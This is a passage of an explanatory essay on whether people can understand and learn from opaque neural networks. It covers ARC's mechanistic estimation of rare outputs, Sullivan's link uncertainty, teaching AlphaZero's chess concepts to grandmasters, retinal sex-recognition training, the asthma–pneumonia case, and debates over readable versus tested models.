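ARC believes the principle because it thinks a result too unlikely to be chance must have a cause in the network's structure, and that an explanation can point to that cause. This view is partly compatible with Wolfram's, although it sounds like the opposite. ARC allows an explanation to include the fact that training searched through many candidates and kept an unusual one. For one of Wolfram's grids, the explanation might be little more than a record of which switches training kept. That would account for the grid's success without describing any mechanism that a person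 would recognise.

### Random networks and rare events

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, showed that a mechanistic estimate can beat sampling in at least one setting. For plain networks with random weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve, they estimated each network's average output without running it.

For example, suppose a single neuron's input follows a standard normal distribution, and the neuron outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its average output is then 1/√(2π), or about 0.3989. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006, while the formula gives the exact answer without any sampling.

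In a wide network, each neuron adds up many inputs, so its total roughly follows a bell curve. Cumulant propagation carries a statistical description of these totals from one layer to the next. The simplest version tracks mainly the averages. More detailed versions also track how pairs of neurons vary together, then add statistics for three or four neurons at a time, which measure how far the totals depart from a bell curve.

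Wu and colleagues proved that for a network of width *n*, their best method needs about *n* times fewer operations than sampling to reach the same accuracy. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a large enough width, a fairly small error tolerance and neurons that apply a polynomial to their input. In experiments with ordinary neurons and a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) adds that the method often takes longer than sampling on a real computer, because the researchers have not tried to optimise it.

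To study rare events, Wu and colleagues changed the network's final step to output 1 if a value was above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output was a probability. They gave their method about as much computation as 5,695 random runs.

Suppose the true probability is 1.8 in a million, about a hundredth of 1/5,695. Then 5,695 runs have only a 1% chance of including even one such event. The sampler's estimate is zero if they include none and about 100 times too high if they include one. At probabilities this low, the mechanistic method's typical error was under 30% of the true value. It remained more accurate than sampling and three other methods until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/5,695.

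This result is an advance in estimation, but it doesn't test the part of the principle about explanations. Random weights contain no learned structure, so the estimating program doesn't need an explanation of them. In a trained network, particular combinations of many neurons can matter a great deal, and the current method would ignore them. ARC compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction. It expects the next step, updating an explanation as training changes the weights, to be much harder.

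ARC wants to build the explanation during training because the finished weights may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that people can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody could, in a reasonable time, learn more from its code than from running it. If someone scrambled a network this way, white-box access would be no better than black-box access. There is no evidence that ordinary training scrambles networks like this, but a method that has to work for every possible network must allow for it.

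According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an overview by one ARC researcher, ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimating program has to use learned structure. The researcher writes that continued failure to find one it fully understands would be "a huge red flag".

### Explanations that nobody can read

ARC expects that a successful explanation of a large network would be written in a formal language, might be as large as the network, and would be just as incomprehensible to people. Only the estimating program would read it. ARC contrasts this "full, algorithmic understanding" with the partial, human understanding that most other interpretability research aims for.

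There is a good case for calling this understanding. An engineer who learned from a model's weights that it fails once in a billion cases, and retrained it to fail less often, would meet much of Sharkey and colleagues' practical standard. It also seems unreasonable to demand a short explanation of the network's computation if none exists. Even compact proofs, which build on a mechanism that people worked out, involve millions of operations that nobody reads.

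But the engineer would know only how often the model fails. That is surface understanding, though much better founded than a test score because it would cover cases too rare to appear in any test. Mechanistic understanding requires an account that predicts what happens when someone changes a step, while the principle requires only good estimates of averages. An explanation that met it might also support such predictions, since the program could repeat its estimate for an altered network. Even then, the account would exist only in the file, and no person would know it. The engineer could ask whether a particular change matters but might not know which changes to ask about. A doctor who wanted to know whether a diagnosis depended on the lungs or on the hospital's scanner would still need someone to turn that into a question for the program.

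ARC does not require the program to check that an explanation is true, and argues that some true statements about how training selected the weights have no short proof. People would therefore have to trust the process that wrote the explanation. They could check the program's estimates for common events against random sampling, but not its estimates for events that happen once in a billion billion cases, where the method would be most useful.

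## What people can learn from a model they cannot read

People cannot learn directly from an explanation that only a program can read. They may still learn from a model whose workings they cannot follow, though philosophers disagree about how much this opacity hinders them.

### Link uncertainty

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that when a model fails to help people understand a phenomenon, such as a disease, the main obstacle is link uncertainty rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

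Sullivan's simplest example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coins on a checkerboard represent households from two groups. If more than 70% of a household's neighbours belong to the other group, it moves to the nearest empty square. When the moves stop, the board is segregated, even though every household would have accepted being in the minority.

Schelling had shown that mild preferences could produce segregation. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation. To explain why real cities are segregated, researchers also needed evidence that people move for this reason. No one tested this for many years, and the tests gave only limited support. Knowing more about the model would not have helped researchers explain segregation in real cities. The model can run on a computer or with coins on a board, and the path of any particular coin doesn't matter.

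Sullivan applies the same reasoning to neural networks, in three steps:

1. People can often ignore how a program carries out a step. A climate model might need 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and there are several ways to program this. The climate scientist only needs to know that the result is right.
2. A network is not a complete black box. Sullivan accepts that a complete one, with only its inputs and outputs known, would leave little room for understanding. But people know how they trained and tested a network, and heat maps give a rough idea of what it relies on.
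3. Equally opaque networks can differ greatly in how much they help people understand, and the difference depends on the outside evidence.

Three networks illustrate the third step:

| What the network predicts | Outside evidence for the link | What it can help people understand |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, from photographs of moles | Strong | Why a particular mole needs a biopsy |
| 78 medical problems, from health records | Mixed | Which patterns in the records deserve further study |
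| Sexual orientation, from photographs on dating sites | Weak, and partly contrary | Very little about the origins of sexual orientation |

Dermatologists already judge moles by their appearance, so the first network builds on established knowledge. The second, called Deep Patient, was surprisingly bad at predicting diabetes without complications. Its makers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so being tested is weak evidence about a patient's health. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the network tracks doctors' decisions to order tests as well as the course of disease.

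The paper on the third network presented it as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. With five photographs of each person, the network's AUC was 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. But many of the features it used reflected grooming and how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones.

### Opacity and evidence are hard to separate

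The three networks are good evidence that the link matters. They don't show that opacity is harmless, because all three are equally opaque. Showing that would require keeping the outside evidence the same and varying the opacity.

The comparison with factorials is also weak. Anyone who knows what a factorial is can work out the correct output for any input, however the program computes it, but nobody has such a rule for a network. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, the image size in a standard collection of handwritten digits, and people have labelled only a tiny fraction of them. A network's rules also emerge in training, unlike the rules of Schelling's model, which he chose himself.

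A more serious problem is that link uncertainty and opacity overlap. Dermatologists know that the colour and outline of a mole can indicate cancer, but this knowledge supports the skin-cancer network only if the network uses those features. If it relied instead on the rulers that doctors sometimes place beside suspicious moles, the dermatology would be irrelevant, and researchers would have to learn something about how the network works to find this out.

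How much this matters depends on what counts as understanding. Researchers can get hypotheses worth testing from a network even if nobody knows how it works. If that counts as understanding, Sullivan's claim is true but modest. Explaining why a disease develops is harder, and a network probably can't help much with that unless people know which features it relies on.

Sullivan's later position is closer to this objection than the original paper suggests. In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, a reply to the philosophers Michael Tamir and Elay Shech, Sullivan wrote that researchers have to ask "which aspects of how the model works need to be known" to reduce link uncertainty in a given case. These aspects can include the importance of each feature. Sullivan still holds that people usually know enough about a network's general workings and should validate it mainly through outside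 evidence and comparisons with other models.

In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) thinks that Sullivan has misidentified the gap in people's understanding. Jensen says that a network has already found informational dependencies, but people don't know the causal mechanism behind them. Jensen calls this mechanism uncertainty and compares networks to phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without explaining what produces it. (Kepler's ellipses are an example.) This seems to describe the networks that recognise sex from retinal photographs well. They leave little doubt that the photographs contain the information, but nobody has identified most of the differences they pick up.

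More accurate predictions may not fill this gap. In *Position*, McCormick (2026) argues that in the kind of data where machine learning does best, many incompatible mechanisms produce essentially the same observed relationships. A coherent explanation that fits the data is therefore weak evidence that it describes the right mechanism. In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) are more hopeful that people can learn from models, but they too want to combine explanation methods with causal reasoning.

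Scientists do not necessarily have to understand a network completely before they trust its outputs. Peters (2024) points out in *Living with Uncertainty* that research done entirely by people can also reach wrong conclusions, so demanding full transparency from AI may set an unusually high standard.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Studies that measure what people have learned are a more direct test. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), researchers tried to teach some of the world's best chess players ideas from AlphaZero. This Google DeepMind program learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person.

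Chess suits the question because there is little link uncertainty. AlphaZero's moves win games, which is good evidence that it has learned about chess and not about some accident of the data. If people can't learn from it, the likely reasons are its opacity and their own limits.

AlphaZero has a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure, which explores what would happen after each move. Schut and colleagues used both to find new ideas:

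1. They picked positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. One version was 75 rating points stronger than the other, so these positions probably involve something that AlphaZero learned late in training.
2. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that its search had considered. They looked for a direction in the network's internal activity that separates the two.
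3. They tested whether each direction could teach another network to play more like AlphaZero.
4. They discarded directions that were no more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.
5. They turned the remaining directions, which they call concepts, into chess puzzles.

In the second step, let *z*ₜ⁺ be the list of numbers that represents the network's activity at step *t* of the preferred line, and *z*ₜ⁻ the same for a worse line. The researchers looked for a list of weights *v*, most of them zero, for which

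*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

The product *v* · *z* measures how strongly a position shows the concept, so this condition fits plans that increase that product. For plans that work by preventing something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

The researchers first tested this method on ideas that already have names, such as standard strategic themes. The directions usually separated new examples correctly. When the researchers pushed the network's activity along the direction for a theme, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme. This is evidence that the network uses such directions to choose moves.

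The teaching test used as its student an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. Schut and colleagues trained the student on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained a student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. The teaching test eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

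The novelty test eliminated 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates passed both tests. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through AlphaZero's network. They kept a concept only if they could consistently reconstruct it more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on the human games. This comparison does not prove that a concept is absent from human play. It also depends on how the network represents human games, so a concept that passes could still be familiar to some players.

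The four grandmasters who took part were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report the scores as percentages without naming the players, and the number of correct answers can be calculated from the percentages and the number of puzzles.

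| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. That is encouraging, but the study is very small, and one player improved by just one puzzle. Even if each player had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would have improved one time in sixteen.

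The study also compares the players only with their own earlier scores. The puzzles in the last round may have been easier, or the players may have learned something more general, such as to expect a quiet, unnatural-looking move. The researchers had guarded against this with the student network by training another network on random positions. A control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions would have made the result much more convincing.

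### What the grandmasters seem to have learned

The players' comments are more informative than the scores. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, to provoke Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to the same square. The pawn move leaves Black's king more vulnerable. In one line that AlphaZero calculated, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still has the better position, but the same sacrifice would lose if Black had not moved the pawn.

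After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster called the move clever and explained in ordinary chess terms why the pawn was now a weakness. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before studying and two of four new ones afterwards.

Another concept involved gaining space instead of winning back lost material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in the first round but missed part of the plan behind it, and chose a different move in a later puzzle on the same concept. In their comments on the last round, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move but played something else, perhaps because they had learned to recognize the idea without learning when to trust it.

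Schut and colleagues think that AlphaZero mostly uses concepts people know, but gives them different weight. Human players learn rules such as bringing the king to safety early. AlphaZero puts less weight on material and more on space and active pieces, and it switches readily between the two sides of the board. If this is right, the grandmasters learned exceptions to rules they already knew, which is probably much easier than learning a completely new concept.

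### Training people to see the difference

In the retinal study, people learned from named features. Delavari and colleagues used a network to find possible differences between men's and women's eyes, then verified five of them in new photographs. They taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists, whom they compared with 31 people without that expertise.

According to the Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute, where the study's leader, Ipek Oruç, does research, both groups were right about 50% of the time before training and about 66% afterwards. Delavari and colleagues report an effect size of *d* = 2.63 for the ophthalmologists. Here *d* compares the gain of about 15 percentage points with the differences between people's scores, and it is very large because those differences were evidently small. Google's network has a similar *d*, but on a different scale, so the trained doctors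 could not necessarily separate male and female eyes nearly as well as the network.

The ophthalmologists did no better than the novices, before or after training. Years of looking at retinas had not taught them these differences, and people with no medical background could see the differences once someone had described them.

The learners also seem to have learned nearly everything the five features offer, since they scored about as well as expected from a classifier that combined all five. More practice with the same features would probably not bring them close to the best networks. Oruç likewise concludes that there are more differences to discover.

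### The machine's method or a usable part of it

Neither study shows that people learned the machine's method. The ophthalmologists scored about the same as the fairly weak network that had suggested the features, but different methods can produce the same score. Comparing their answers photograph by photograph would be a better test. If the ophthalmologists and the network were each right on 66% of pairs and their mistakes were unrelated, they would give the same answer on about 55% of pairs (0.66² + 0.34²). If they used the same method, they would agree on almost all pairs, including those they got wrong.

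In chess, the difference in method is clear without such a test. AlphaZero chooses its moves partly by searching through far more positions than a person can examine. The grandmasters saw a few of the resulting lines and drew their own conclusions about what made them good. Freeborn argues that the variables inside a network are often misaligned with the natural variables of its subject, so translating them into human terms may always leave something out.

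Learning only part of what a model can detect can still be useful. The retinal result supports Sullivan, because people learned something true about eyes although nobody knows whether the network relies on the five features. Measurements on new photographs provided the link. But opacity limited how much people learned, because the network's pictures and heat maps led the researchers to only a small part of what the best networks can detect. In chess, the link was hardly in doubt, but extracting a few teachable ideas required access to the network's internal activity, and nearly all the candidate ideas failed.

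### Asthma and pneumonia

Hospitals also have to decide whether to use a model that nobody can read. In the best-known example, researchers in the 1990s trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, partly so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for a standard statistical formula.

Another model, trained on the same data, consisted of rules people could read. One rule was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment more than offset the added risk from asthma. The researchers decided not to use the network on patients because they worried it had learned the same pattern, along with others they couldn't see.

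An invented example shows why more testing on old records would not have helped. Suppose that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they get intensive care, but 20% would die at home. Among other patients, 10% die. A model that gives patients with asthma a 5% risk is perfectly accurate on the hospital's records, and will stay so on next year's if treatment doesn't change. But if the hospital uses the model to decide whom to send home, it will send home the patients with asthma, who most need to stay.

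Sullivan describes this as a model that found a real empirical link but did not represent the target of interest. It predicted death under existing treatment, but doctors wanted to know who needed treatment. This description is fair, though people noticed the problem only because they could read one of the models.

### Readable models or tested ones

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that people should use readable models from the start. A simplified explanation of a black box has to be wrong somewhere, because a fully correct one would be a copy of the model. If the explanation gives the same answer as the black box in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and a patient cannot tell which group they are in. Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate,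 especially when the data consist of meaningful items such as age and previous illnesses.

The pneumonia data support Rudin. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem and built a readable model about as accurate as the less readable methods they compared it with. The model adds up separate contributions from each factor and some pairs of factors, so a doctor can see that asthma lowers the predicted risk and correct the model.

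In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez defends simple stand-ins, such as a short decision tree trained to imitate a black box. Páez accepts that they are often less accurate, but thinks they can give ordinary users a basic idea of what a model can and can't do. This is a reasonable use for them, but it does not answer Rudin's objection when someone has to decide about a single patient.

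Readable models are harder to build for images, because a single pixel means nothing to a doctor. One compromise is a network that adds up evidence from small patches. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (2025) tested one that detects diabetic eye disease. Six ophthalmologists graded photographs without help, then with the network's answer and confidence, and then also with boxes around up to 12 patches that contributed most to its score. Screening was faster and more accurate with the model's help, but six readers is a small group, and three of them co-wrote the paper. The method also relies on doctors recognising what the boxes contain. They can recognise bleeding caused by diabetes, but they could not have learned from boxes on a photograph how to distinguish a man's retina from a woman's.

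The philosopher Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), questions whether medicine should insist on explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they use lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism is still uncertain, because they have evidence that these treatments work. London adds that theories about the causes of disease are often incomplete or wrong, so treatments need testing even when the explanation for them is convincing. Patients might be worse off if a hospital rejected a more accurate model because nobody could explain it.

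Rudin's and London's positions are closer than they look. Rudin's proposed rule would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions only when a readable model performs equally well, so it would allow a black box that is clearly better. Rudin also accepts that readable models can take more work and expertise to build. London wants hospitals to use a model only for tasks it has been tested on, and accepts that associations in its training data do not show what would happen if doctors changed a patient's treatment.

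They mainly disagree about which kind of check to rely on, and the asthma case shows a weakness in both. Reading the rule helped because doctors already knew that asthma is dangerous. A rule based on an unfamiliar feature, such as the length of the blood vessels in the retina, might be just as misleading without looking wrong to anyone. Testing would have caught the problem only if researchers had tested the decisions made with the model as well as its predictions, for instance by comparing hospitals that used it with hospitals that did not. The evidence for lithium comes from trials that made this kind of comparison, between patients who took it and patients who did not. An AUC calculated from old records is much weaker evidence, and a hospital with nothing better has good reason to prefer a model its doctors can read.

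### Correct answers in mathematics

Mathematics is an extreme case because people or computers can check a proof step by step, after which no experiment is needed to confirm the answer. If people lacked only evidence that an answer is correct, mathematicians should have few complaints about AI-generated proofs.

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of mathematics, which is understanding. In their view, AI companies harm the field by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

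Sullivan's claim is about understanding phenomena in the world and explicitly leaves mathematical explanations for later work, so this does not refute it. But it shows that London's argument depends on what people want from an answer. A patient who takes lithium wants to get better and can do so without knowing why the drug works, but mathematicians often want to know whether a statement is true because they hope to learn from the reason.

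A proof is also much easier to learn from than a network's weights. Its steps are written out, so mathematicians can look for the main idea, simplify the argument and try the method on other problems. This work takes time, and a company that only wants to know whether its model can solve the problem has little reason to do it.
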